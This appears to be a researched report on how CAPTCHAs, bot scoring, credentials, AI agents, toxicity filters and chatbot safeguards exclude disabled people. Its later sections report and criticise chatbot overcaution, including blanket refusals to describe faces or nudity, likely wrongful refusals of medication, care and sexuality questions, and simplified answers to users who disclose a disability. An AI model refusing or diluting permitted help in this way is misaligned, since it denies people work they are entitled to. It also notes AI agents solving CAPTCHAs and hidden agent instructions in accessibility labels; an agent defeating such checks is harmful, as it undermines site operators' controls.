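The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, has warned since 2003 that CAPTCHAs exclude some disabled people. In the first warning, *Inaccessibility of Visually-Oriented Anti-Robot Tests*, May (2003) explained that the puzzles often made it impossible for people who are blind or have low vision or dyslexia to open an account or buy something. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2018) was a draft replacement for a 2005 version. In *Updated Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA Note Published*, Sajka (2019) announced the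 finished update, which had gone through three rounds of public comment. Sajka, White and Cooper (2021) revised it again, in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, to cover newer methods.

The usual alternative for blind people is a recording of spoken words or digits, which the site distorts and covers with noise so that speech recognition software cannot make them out, but often people can't either. When Hotmail introduced such a recording, none of four test listeners with good hearing could understand it, according to a 2003 news report that May cites. Sajka and colleagues add that visitors can look at a picture for as long as they like but have to replay a recording, and some sites play a new one each time. Listeners may also mistake background noise for part of the answer, or not know whether to type "7" or "seven".

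Screen readers can make audio CAPTCHAs harder by talking over the recording. When a blind visitor presses play and then moves to the answer box, the screen reader announces the box while the recording is running. Sajka and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind people gave more correct answers when they could control the recording without leaving the answer box. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the page's design rather than the puzzle.

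W3C's accessibility guidelines allow a picture puzzle if the site also offers a version for another sense. This helps blind people who hear well and deaf people who see well, but not deafblind people, whom May described as "left in the lurch". Many deafblind people read the web on a braille display, which shows text, and neither version of the puzzle contains text. A written question would work on a braille display, but it would exclude other people and is easy for programs to read.

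| Puzzle | What the visitor has to do | Who may be unable to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Read letters in a picture and type them | Blind people, people with low vision or dyslexia |
| Audio | Make out words or digits through noise | Deaf people, people with hearing loss or an auditory processing disorder |
| Picture selection | Pick the pictures that show a given object | Blind people, people with a visual processing disorder |
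| Logic or arithmetic | Work out an answer | People with dyscalculia or another cognitive disability |
| Slider or small game | Drag or steer something on the screen | Blind people, people with limited hand use |

Sajka and colleagues quote an estimate by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, that a CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds on average. They expect disabled people to take longer but know of no reliable figure. They also cite several experiments with blind users but don't report how often those users succeeded.

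The most consistent evidence about blind people comes from surveys by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) reports that screen reader users in the 2023–24 survey ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web, ahead of ambiguous links, pages that change unexpectedly and missing picture descriptions. CAPTCHAs have ranked at or near the top for over a decade, even though the common types have changed a great deal.

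These rankings show which problems trouble screen reader users most, but not how often a CAPTCHA stops them. The respondents are volunteers, too. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11* was open until 31 August 2026, with results due in September. It also invited people who use a screen reader only to test websites. These testers can look at the screen when a CAPTCHA appears, so their answers may understate the difficulty for blind people.

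### Why harder puzzles exclude more people

Current AI can solve most familiar text and image puzzles, according to Chong's *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), but its record is uneven. In September 2026, Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* described a powerful Claude model that took so long on a simple odd-one-out test that the test expired. It also described unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had cleared all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA-themed game.

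When programs get better at solving a CAPTCHA, its designers tend to make it harder. Sajka and colleagues describe how designers responded to better character recognition by distorting text more heavily, until even people with good sight could not read the letters reliably. People with low vision have this trouble at much lower levels of distortion.

If a visitor has to get all six letters of a puzzle right, a small chance of error on each letter adds up to a larger chance of failing the whole puzzle. The same happens across the steps of an identity check.

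| Visitor and distortion | Each letter right | Passes in one attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sight, light distortion | 98% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Good sight, heavy distortion | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Low vision, light distortion | 85% | 38% | 76% |
| Low vision, heavy distortion | 70% | 12% | 31% |

The letter-reading rates are invented, but they show why a site owner may not notice the harm. If the site allows three attempts, the heavier distortion barely affects most visitors, but it cuts the share of people with low vision who pass from about three-quarters to less than a third.

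Chong proposes two new kinds of puzzle, chosen because people should find them easy and AI models do badly on them. One spells letters with patterns of keyboard symbols. A screen reader will read the pattern as a long string of slashes and underscores if the site supplies it as text, and will have nothing to read if it is a picture. The other puzzle asks a question about a recording with overlapping voices or noise, which would be hard for many people with hearing loss. Chong acknowledges that the recordings may be unfair to people listening in a second language, and that some tasks that are hard for AI don't suit elderly or disabled people.

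Making a puzzle accessible can also make it weaker, because a program can use any information the site gives to a screen reader. Sajka and colleagues point out that a program might be able to play a CAPTCHA game that has good screen reader support. Audio puzzles are also vulnerable to programs. Researchers at the University of Maryland built one that solved Google's audio puzzles 90% of the time.

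Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used CAPTCHA service, later began to withhold the audio version from some visitors and show them a message that started "Your computer or network may be sending automated queries". Sajka and colleagues say this suddenly locked out people who had relied on the recordings. A sighted visitor who saw the same message could go back to the pictures.

Attackers can hire people to solve the puzzles instead of using a program, a weakness May described in 2003. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) puts the current price at $1 to $4 per thousand puzzles. Spammers who hire sighted workers can therefore pass a visual test that blind customers fail.

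Puzzles also put off people who could solve them. A United Nations University blog post cites a sign-up form whose completion rate rose from 48% to 64% of visitors after invisible spam detection replaced its CAPTCHA. The figures cover only one form on one site, and they do not distinguish people who could not solve the puzzle from people who did not want to.

### Scoring how visitors behave

Software can also look for signs of a program without setting a puzzle. Paul and colleagues explain how this usually works:

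1. The website loads a script from a provider such as Google or Cloudflare when the page opens.
2. The script records how the visitor uses the page and what the browser and device are like.
3. The provider turns these observations into a score and gives the browser a token, a short code that stands for the result.
4. The website's server sends the token back to the provider to confirm the result, then decides whether to let the visitor continue.

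According to United Nations University, reCAPTCHA's inputs include mouse movements, clicks, previously visited websites, the IP address, whether the visitor has logged in, and details of the device such as its fonts and graphics card. Ticking the "I'm not a robot" checkbox proves little, and the decision depends mainly on the other data the script has collected. reCAPTCHA v3, which Google released in 2018, has no checkbox and only returns a score.

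Sajka and colleagues welcome this approach because it spares visitors a puzzle they might fail. But assistive technology can produce some of the same patterns as a bot. A mouse pointer speeds up, slows down and often overshoots as it crosses the page, while someone who moves between links with the Tab key leaves no pointer path. A screen reader can activate a button without the pointer moving towards it. Speech recognition can insert a whole sentence at once, as a script would.

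Bot detectors may mistake someone who controls a computer with a single switch for a program. Switch users often rely on scanning, in which the software highlights each item on the page in turn and the user presses the switch at the right one. If the highlight moves once a second, the gaps between selections will be close to whole numbers of seconds. A detector that treats regular timing as a sign of automation could rate the user as less likely to be human, even though the regularity comes from their equipment.

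It is much less clear how often this happens. Paul and colleagues cite earlier work and write that behaviour scoring "may inadvertently discriminate" against people with motor impairments or unusual ways of using a computer, but they do not measure the effect. Sajka and colleagues come closer to direct evidence, reporting widespread observations that people who navigate by keyboard no longer pass the reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox and get a traditional puzzle instead. Yet their own tests on Google's demonstration page, with various browsers and operating systems, mostly succeeded.

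Both findings could be correct, because the score depends on more than the keyboard. Sajka and colleagues found that private browsing and blocked cookies can also trigger the puzzle. A keyboard user with a long history of ordinary browsing might therefore pass while another who has just cleared their browser fails. To isolate the effect of assistive technology, researchers would need the same people to complete the same page in the same browser, first with a mouse and then with a keyboard, switch or screen reader. For people who cannot use a mouse, someone else would have to do the mouse test on their computer.

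Behaviour scoring could reduce the number of people excluded while directing a larger share of the remaining puzzles to those least able to solve them. Suppose 1,000 people visit a site and 20 of them are blind and cannot solve its picture puzzle. If everyone gets the puzzle, the site turns away all 20. If scoring lets 95% of sighted visitors and 60% of blind visitors skip the puzzle, only 57 people get it, 8 of whom are blind. Blind people then make up 14% of those who get a puzzle, up from 2%. Because the site shows 94% fewer puzzles, its owner may conclude that the problem has gone away.

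Each website decides what to do after a doubtful score. Google advises sites to send a code to the visitor's phone, pass the post to a moderator or combine the score with other information. Sajka and colleagues worry that many owners will choose a traditional puzzle because it is familiar. A phone code suits more people than a puzzle, but a code sent by voice call excludes deaf people, and some blind people have no phone on which they can read a text message.

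Slow typists can also run into a time limit. Paul and colleagues report that reCAPTCHA's tokens expire after two minutes. Someone who ticks the checkbox and then needs five minutes to fill in the rest of the form may have to repeat the check.

Scoring poses a particular privacy risk for disabled people, because records of how someone moves around a page could reveal that they use a screen reader or have a tremor. Sajka and colleagues say disabled people generally want to decide when to disclose a disability online, and a script that runs as the page opens does not give them that choice.

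Sites have simpler options that record less. Proof of work makes the visitor's browser do a calculation that takes little computing for one visit but a lot for a program making millions. The visitor doesn't have to do anything, though the calculation can be slow on an old computer. A honeypot is a form field that people cannot see and programs tend to fill in. A screen reader may still read it out if the site hides it badly, so it needs a clear label. Sajka and colleagues give the example of Hilton's sign-in page, where the field is labelled as being for robots, with an instruction to leave it blank.

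### Devices and tokens that vouch for the visitor

Device attestation replaces the puzzle with cryptographic proof that the visitor's device is genuine. Sajka and colleagues describe a version that Cloudflare proposed in 2021. When the website requests proof, the visitor activates a security key or a phone's built-in security chip, usually by touching it or scanning a fingerprint. The device signs the request with a secret key, and the website checks a chain of certificates that leads back to a trusted manufacturer. The fingerprint stays on the device, so the check does not reveal the visitor's identity to the website.

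For a blind person with a suitable phone, this can replace an impossible puzzle with a single touch. Sajka and colleagues also like that people can choose whichever approved device suits them. Someone who cannot give a fingerprint, for instance, could use a phone that accepts a PIN.

People without an approved device lose out. They could include someone using a computer in a library or day centre, someone who keeps an old phone because their switch works with it, and someone whose communication aid runs specialised software that the device's maker has not certified. A disabled person may have spent months setting up equipment that works for them, so having to buy a newer phone is a much bigger demand than it sounds. The number of people affected would depend on which devices websites trust and whether those sites offer another way to pass the check.

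An approved device also shows only that someone has a piece of hardware. The check depends on attackers not finding it worthwhile to buy thousands of these devices. If they do, websites may add further checks, and disabled visitors could face a puzzle again.

Paul and colleagues propose using a thermal camera instead. Their system takes one image when the visitor submits a form and looks for the heat pattern of a human body. They compared it with reCAPTCHA v2 in a study of 50 people, 20 of whom had a visual impairment. The thermal check was faster and more accurate, and the visually impaired participants did about as well with it as the others. But Paul and colleagues were testing their own system, and few phones or laptops have a thermal camera. The detection software also makes some mistakes, with an accuracy of 96.7% in separate tests.

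Anonymous tokens let one successful check count on many websites. In a system called Privacy Pass, a visitor solves one puzzle and receives a batch of tokens, then uses one whenever a participating site would otherwise show another puzzle. The issuer signs each token without seeing its contents, so it cannot later tell where a particular person used it. Having to solve only one puzzle would greatly help someone who needs several minutes and a friend's assistance to do it, but anyone who cannot solve the first puzzle gets no tokens.

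A newer proposal might remove the first puzzle. Gadget Review's *Cloudflare, Chrome, Edge, and Firefox Are Building a Way to Kill CAPTCHAs* describes Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Mozilla Firefox and Shopify are developing together. A site that already trusts a visitor, for example because they have logged in, would vouch for their browser to other sites without revealing who they are.

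This would suit disabled people who already have accounts and use their own browser. It would do less for someone opening their first account, sharing a relative's computer or clearing their browser after each session. Websites also commonly put CAPTCHAs on the forms that create accounts, so a person who cannot solve one may be unable to build up the trust that would let them skip later ones.

Tokens also have a drawback for websites. Chong notes that a person can pass their tokens to an AI agent. Linking each token to a named person to prevent this would make it possible to track that person from site to site.

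### Credentials that certify a person

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one. Ideally, it does not reveal who the holder is. Without the limit of one each, a spammer could get 10,000 credentials and be no easier to stop than one with 10,000 programs. May described a forerunner in 2003, in which a central authority would issue certificates, perhaps in person, to get close to "a one-person-one-vote system".

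Issuers can enforce the limit by scanning the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. World, formerly called Worldcoin, issues credentials this way. The scanner converts the iris pattern into a code, which the issuer compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none match, the issuer treats the person as new.

Someone without a usable iris pattern cannot be compared this way. Some people are born without irises, a condition called aniridia, and others have lost both eyes. Involuntary eye movements, a drooping eyelid or a scarred cornea can also prevent a clear scan. May noted that retinal scanning, which examines the back of the eye, "does not work for a user who was born without eyes". An iris scan also fails to capture an image for that person, and retrying will not help. Someone with one healthy eye should be able to enrol if the issuer accepts a single iris.

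Sajka and colleagues say biometric systems should let people choose among several unrelated features, such as a fingerprint or a face. This works well for unlocking a phone, but it is harder for a credential limited to one per person. The issuer cannot compare a fingerprint or a passport with a database of irises, so a person with healthy eyes could enrol once with an iris scan and again with a passport.

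The issuer could allow the passport route only for people who prove that they cannot be scanned, but that would amount to a register of disabled people. May objected to a similar plan in 2003 because users would have to signal their disability to every site and would face the stigma of registering to receive the same service as everyone else. The credential could look the same whichever route someone took, so that it would not reveal a disability to sites, but the stigma of registering would remain.

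A better answer may be to tolerate some duplicates. If each route checks for repeat applications, a second route gives a dishonest person at most one extra credential. That hardly matters to a discussion forum trying to keep out thousands of fake accounts, but it would matter greatly in an election. May drew a similar distinction between sites that only need to control access to a privilege, sites that need to know a visitor is human, and sites that need to know exactly who the visitor is. The risk of shutting people out grows with each level. Most sites that use CAPTCHAs do not need to know that a visitor is unique.

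### When an AI agent is the assistive technology

An AI agent can operate a website for its user by filling in forms, comparing products or booking a ticket. For someone who struggles with every menu and button, telling an agent what they want may be the first practical way to use a site. Conffab's *Accessibility and the agentic web* quotes the accessibility consultancy TetraLogical on a shopping assistant that finds clothes matching a person's requirements, answers questions about them and lets the person choose what to buy. TetraLogical describes the technology as "nascent" but already in use.

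Bot detection exists to stop programs from using websites as people do, and agents are programs that do this. Suppose a blind person asks an agent to book a train. The agent finds the train and fills in the form, but then the site shows a picture puzzle. If the agent hands control back, the user faces the barrier that the agent was supposed to remove. If the agent solves the puzzle, it defeats a check meant to keep programs out. The site's operator has no obvious way to distinguish this booking from one made for a ticket tout.

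Flanagan (2026) explains in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* that a browser turns each page into an accessibility tree, a structured list of its elements. Screen readers use this list to describe the page, and AI agents increasingly use it to operate the page. For a button, the list gives a name, such as "Pay now", and shows whether the button is available. Flanagan thinks business spending on making sites work for agents could help disabled people, harm them or make little difference.

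*Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes Mike Wyrzykowski of Apple's Safari team, who argued that an agent acting for a user "is, in effect, assistive technology" and that sites should not single it out. Wyrzykowski was explaining why Safari opposes WebMCP, not discussing CAPTCHAs. WebMCP is a proposed way for websites to offer agents ready-made actions so that they don't have to click through the page. Its proposers say it "is not designed for ingestion by accessibility technology", so agents could get a better version of a site than people using a screen reader.

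When a disabled person uses an AI agent for a single task, blocking the agent has much the same effect as blocking their screen reader. The comparison with assistive technology is weaker as a general rule, because a screen reader user normally chooses each step and moves at human speed, while one person can run many agents at once. Websites have reason to worry about the combined traffic. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) reports that people initiated less than half of the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network in 2026, and that by September AI agents were making over 18 times as many requests a day as they had a year before. Both figures come from Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots.

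These figures don't show how many agent users are disabled or how often websites block them. Le Hegaret also cites data from the security company HUMAN showing that only 2.3% of agent visits in June 2026 were to checkout and payment pages. CAPTCHAs may have stopped some agents before they reached those pages, but people may also prefer to let an agent search and then make the payment themselves.

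Many people use the same agent service, and Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that a website can identify the service but not the user behind it. If one customer abuses the site, the owner may block the whole service, which shuts out every disabled person who relies on it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a partial remedy called a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account with the agent service. A site can use it to act against that account without affecting the others. A coalition whose members have not been named plans to take work on agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules.

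A hashed user ID would protect disabled people from being blocked for someone else's conduct, but sites could still refuse to let their agents in. An agent could send a signal that its user is disabled, but attackers would soon program theirs to send the same signal, and honest users would be disclosing a disability to every site they visit.

A site can limit what each account does without knowing who or what is operating it. May suggested in 2003 that a ticket site could allow each user a few searches a day, which would be enough for a person but of little use to a program trying to buy up a concert's tickets. The same limit would let a disabled person use an agent at an ordinary pace. Site owners would need to set the limit carefully, since an agent may load more pages than a person does for the same purchase.

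### What W3C has proposed

In October 2026, W3C's strategy team took up the wider question in Le Hegaret's paper, written for discussion at W3C's annual meeting. The paper is not a standard or an agreed W3C position. Le Hegaret treats browsers and AI agents as two kinds of software people use to reach the web, and argues that they will have to work together while handling consent, privacy and liability properly.

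Accessibility.build's *W3C’s Plan for the Agentic Web Puts Accessibility First on Paper* (2026) summarises what W3C's proposals would mean for disabled people. A draft declaration includes the principle "Accessibility for people comes first". Working groups would list the needs of agents and of people, and people's needs would take priority in a conflict. W3C would also discourage developers from hiding instructions for agents in the labels that screen readers use, where a blind person would hear them instead of a useful description.

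Cornelißen (2026), in *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web*, reports a proposal that agents should be able to prove they are acting for a person without knowing that person's passwords. Such proof could give websites a reason to let an agent through without a puzzle. The paper also opposes replacing the web people can use themselves with AI-only access. Keeping that web available would protect disabled people who do not want an agent or cannot afford one.

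The proposals still need a group to develop them, and *Reflections from TPAC 2026* (de Vries, 2026) reports broad consensus at W3C's annual meeting to form an Agentic Web Working Group. That group would have to settle whether agents should use WebMCP or the same page code as everyone else. W3C's accessibility specialists had discussed WebMCP in July, and the minutes (W3C, 2026) record unresolved concerns about privacy and accessibility.

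Consent is another open question. Cornelißen reports that the paper calls for real approval before an agent takes an important step, but also warns that people who have to confirm everything will click without reading. For a switch user, each extra confirmation may take many seconds of scanning. Someone with an intellectual disability may need a plain summary of what the agent is about to do. Accessibility.build argues that the paper's sections on consent, forms, payments and handing control back to a person do not account for disabled people.

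The train booking failed when the agent handed control back to its user. An agent that stops at a puzzle and asks its user to finish the job keeps a human in charge only if that person can complete the puzzle. Proof that the agent acts for a real person could make the puzzle unnecessary if websites agree to accept it. A site owner who wants no agents at all could still refuse.

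## Content filters, chatbot safeguards and detectors of AI-written text

After someone passes the CAPTCHA and opens an account, other software checks what they write and post. These checks rarely require a movement or a photograph, so failing to capture one matters less. Most of their mistakes come from what the software has learned about words and pictures, and from the rules people wrote for it.

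### How a harmless word raises a toxicity score

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a message rude or hateful. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and it gives weight to words that occur more often in the toxic ones. If "blind" or "deaf" often appears in toxic comments, the word can raise the estimate even when a blind or deaf person uses it to describe themselves.

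Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, using Perspective, a Google service that scores comments from 0 to 1. They entered short sentences that differed only in the person described.

| Person described | "I am…" | "I will fight for…" |
|---|---|---|
| A person / people | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| A tall person | 0.03 | not reported |
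| Blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| With mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |

A site that blocked everything scoring above 0.5 would have removed both sentences about mental illness. With a threshold of 0.4, it would also have removed the two about deaf people.

In a larger test, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people, and measured how much the score changed. Phrases that American guidelines recommend, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised the score by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.057 for phrases the guidelines discourage, such as "a slow learner".

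An average rise of 0.007 would change few decisions, though some types of disability had a stronger effect. The average is much smaller than the differences in the table, probably because a typical Reddit sentence contains many other words that affect the score, while "a deaf person" makes up most of "I am a deaf person". The filter was therefore most likely to block introductions and short messages in which people mentioned their disability.

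To look for a cause, Hutchinson and colleagues examined a public collection of labelled comments. Of the 4,889 that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. In terms of odds:

odds of toxicity, any comment: 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 0.09

odds of toxicity, comment mentioning mental illness: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.27

Comments in this collection that mentioned mental illness had roughly three times the odds of being toxic as other comments, so a classifier trained on it could learn to give them higher toxicity scores. Yet nearly four-fifths of them were harmless. Comments that mentioned mental illness also referred unusually often to guns, homelessness and drugs, which may have strengthened the association.

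The same explanation is only an inference for blindness and deafness, because the collection had fewer than 100 comments for each of the other types of disability. This shortage could be part of the problem, since a classifier trained on few ordinary sentences about deaf people has little to offset the hostile ones.

The harm depends on what a site does with the score. Some sites remove messages automatically, some use scores to decide which messages a moderator reads first, and some ask writers to reconsider their wording. Disabled people are more likely than others to write about disability, so all three would happen to them more often.

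*Automated Ableism* (Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) found statistically significant bias against disabled people in two versions of a toxicity model other than Perspective, and in four tools that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

### Abuse that the filters miss

Filters can also let through ableism (prejudice against disabled people), which often contains no insult. The survey in *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) has separate questions on how hostile an environment a comment creates and how far it carries discriminatory attitudes or stereotypes, since a friendly comment can still carry them.

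For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones. Three toxicity classifiers and four language models scored all the comments, as did 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States. The table shows average scores on a scale where 10 is the worst. The classifiers have no separate score for ableism.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Toxicity of harmless comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
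|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Azure | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

The classifiers' low scores are not conclusive, because a site can compensate by lowering its threshold. But a lower threshold can't correct a classifier that ranks comments in the wrong order. Azure (0.56) and OpenAI's tool (0.57) correlated more closely with disabled people's toxicity ratings than the language models did (0.36 to 0.51), while Perspective (0.36) matched the lowest language model. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. However, the language models' figures cover only the ableist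 comments, while the classifiers' may cover all 200, which would make the classifiers' ranking look better.

Some of the largest disagreements between disabled participants and the language models were over compliments. Participants gave a toxicity score of 9.67 to a comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Participants gave 8.40 to praise for a blind person's fashion sense, which Gemini scored at 2.60. Many participants wanted explanations that would educate the person who wrote the comment, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a site should delete it. They complained that the language models' explanations were generic or judgmental.

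Language models can also mistake a complaint about abuse for abuse. In one study, a comment said that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still affects them. Disabled people gave the comment an ableism score of 1.33, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A filter using the models' scores might silence the people it was supposed to protect. The study is weak evidence of how often this happens, since it had only 25 harmless comments and each person rated at most ten comments.

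The models in that study date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer evidence is patchy. *ABLEIST* (2025), a study of hiring scenarios written by language models, also tests how well a language model labels different kinds of ableism without being shown examples. On its lowest reasoning setting, the model was right about tokenism 82% of the time but about infantilisation, treating disabled adults like children, only 66% of the time. On the next setting up, it was right about tokenism 92% of the time and infantilisation 65% of the time.

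No recent published study appears to have repeated the 2020 substitution test on the models that platforms use now. A language model can take account of a whole sentence, so it should be much less likely to treat "I am a deaf person" as abuse. It is less clear whether it handles slang, reclaimed slurs and angry posts about discrimination equally well.

### Software errors and human rules

When a platform hides or rejects disabled people's posts, the cause may be a classifier's mistake or a rule that someone chose. Better software corrects only the classifier's mistakes.

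Human moderators applied TikTok's restrictions on disabled users, which leaked documents revealed in 2019. Gizmodo Australia reported that moderators had about 30 seconds to watch a video and decide whether its maker was a "special user". If so, only people in the maker's own country could see it. Once the video passed 6,000 views, TikTok kept it out of the "For You" feed, through which most videos reach their audience. The rules applied until at least September 2019.

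TikTok called this a "blunt and temporary policy" to reduce bullying and said it had ended, according to Business Insider. Bullying was a real problem, but the policy dealt with it by hiding the potential victims, so recognizing disability more accurately would have made the policy more harmful.

Facebook rejected advertisements for adaptive clothing, which is designed for disabled people, mainly because of a classifier error. The New York Times' *Why Is Facebook Rejecting These Fashion Ads?* (2021) describes a brand that submitted two advertisements for trousers, one showing a woman standing and the other a woman in a wheelchair. Facebook approved the first but rejected the second under its ban on promoting medical devices, apparently because its system had responded to the wheelchair instead of the trousers.

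The brand appealed and won, but the same thing happened with its next submissions, four times in about three months. Each correction took around ten days. An online marketplace said the system had misclassified at least 200 of its roughly 1,000 adaptive products as medical equipment. The system also accepted one size of another company's shirt and rejected a different size, which is hard to explain by any policy. Facebook apologised and said its systems should not have flagged several of the listings.

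Choices made by people at Facebook turned these errors into a lasting problem. Facebook did not tell sellers which word or part of a picture had caused a rejection, so they had to guess. Software also handled much of the appeals process, and a successful appeal evidently did not prevent later rejections. One company hired an outside agency partly because the agency could reach a Facebook employee by phone.

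Some products were also borderline cases. Facebook classed cups that attach to wheelchairs as medical equipment and blocked them, while their maker considered them more like cups for a pushchair. Someone has to decide whether the ban should cover everyday accessories before a classifier can apply it to them.

Some respondents to Face Equality International's survey found content warnings on pictures of their faces. This suggests that such problems have continued, although the warnings could have resulted from software, a moderator's decision or another user's complaint.

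### Describing faces to blind people

A blind person can now photograph almost anything and ask a chatbot what it is. In March 2023 Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe users' photographs. By September the tool had 16,000 testers, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). Testers repeatedly said they wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

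Access to these descriptions was intermittent. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reported that Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand, lost them during the test. By 8 September, a member of AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, had celebrated their return, writing "We've even got faces back" (AppleVis, 2023). About a week later, the app stopped describing any picture containing a face, according to Redmond, who writes for the charity Vision Ireland.

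In its statement *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023), Be My Eyes attributed the missing descriptions to "legitimate privacy considerations" but agreed with users that the result was frustrating. The next day the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked why, the chief executive confirmed only that it was working.

In its statement, Be My Eyes distinguished between describing a face and identifying it, which helps clarify the dispute. A description might mention a beard, a smile or grey hair, while identification names the person. OpenAI worried about privacy law and biased remarks on people's appearance. It planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and it trained the model to refuse requests for identification. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of these requests.

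There is a strong case for letting apps describe strangers' expressions to blind people. Sighted people can see a stranger's expression without asking permission, so a description gives a blind person no unusual power. The stranger loses a little privacy because the app sends their picture to a company's computers, but the company can reduce that harm by deleting pictures promptly.

Naming strangers is different, since a sighted person cannot usually learn a passer-by's name by looking. A tool that named strangers would also be useful to stalkers, and restricting it to blind people would require them to prove their disability. But sighted people recognise friends and colleagues all the time, and a general refusal to identify people stops blind people from using an app to do the same. An app could allow this by comparing faces only with those of people who had agreed to let the user store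 their picture.

Redmond compares the problem to a taxi driver who objects to dogs but has to accept a passenger's guide dog, which shows that one person's access can outweigh another's objection. But a record of someone's face may last for years, much longer than a taxi ride. Redmond also found that the line between describing and identifying people was unreliable, because the tool once named someone without being asked.

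Blind people can now get descriptions of their appearance from AI models. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how the journalist Milagros Costabel uses Be My Eyes to check how she looks. In 2023, the concern was that the model did not comment on faces. Now that it does, Costabel worries that it may make blind users feel worse about their own, because it learned from conventional standards of beauty.

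Companies are still deciding what to do about identifying people in photographs. In March 2025 Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, described a shift "from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*). Jang was discussing image generation, so the statement does not establish whether ChatGPT will name a person in a photograph.

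Meta has come closer to offering face recognition to the public. In June 2026 it removed the code for an unreleased feature called NameTag from its smart glasses app, a day after WIRED found it, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). A month later its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was exploring several uses for face recognition, including helping visually impaired people, according to *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026). That use is valuable, but a company could also cite it to justify a product it intends to sell to everyone. Whatever the original reason for the feature, the risk to bystanders depends on how many people wear the glasses and whose faces the glasses can match.

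### Refusals, simplified answers and false alarms

AppleVis members who got face descriptions back noticed that the app still would not describe nudity or sex toys. One accepted this for the sake of everything else the tool did. Another wrote, "Looks like we are children and they are our parents". Sighted adults can decide whether to look at such a picture, but a blind adult who gets no description may not even learn that it is explicit, and so cannot decide to delete it.

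Text questions could trigger similar safeguards. Someone with severe spasticity might ask about the highest safe dose of a muscle relaxant, a carer might ask how to stop an adult from leaving the house at night, and a person with a spinal injury might ask detailed questions about sex. Each question resembles one that a chatbot has reason to treat carefully. No published test appears to measure how often chatbots wrongly refuse disabled people's questions about medication, sexuality or care.

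*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) examines a milder form of overprotection, in which the chatbot answers but simplifies. It compares answers to the same question with and without a mention of the user's disability. The test used 500 questions on subjects from mathematics to sport, 26 ways of disclosing a disability and five freely available models, producing 65,000 pairs of answers. The paper argues that simplification imposes an "inclusion tax" on disabled users, who have to ask again for the full answer, hide their disability or accept the simplified version.

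The paired design is good because only the disclosure changes. The difference needs more careful interpretation, because the study scores observable features of the text with fixed weights, and a shorter or plainer answer is not always worse. Some people with a cognitive disability would welcome one, but a blind person who asks about calculus has no reason to want less calculus in the answer. Researchers could use the same method to test whether disclosing a disability makes a chatbot more likely to refuse.

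A chatbot may also check messages for signs that the user is at risk of suicide or self-harm. There seem to be no published tests of whether these checks misread autistic people or others who write very literally, but they plausibly could. An autistic person who is asked whether they ever think about death might answer "yes, often" because they are reading about Roman funerals. Someone with chronic pain may write "I can't live like this" when asking for help finding a better cushion. A detector that looks for expressions of distress might also miss a person who states a plan to die in a flat, factual tone, which is the more dangerous error.

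Even a good crisis detector is likely to raise more false alarms than real ones, because few conversations involve a crisis. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations do, and the detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 real crises and 999 other conversations. If all 100,000 conversations came from a group whose way of writing raised the false alarm rate to 3%, there would be about 3,000 false alarms for the same 90 real ones.

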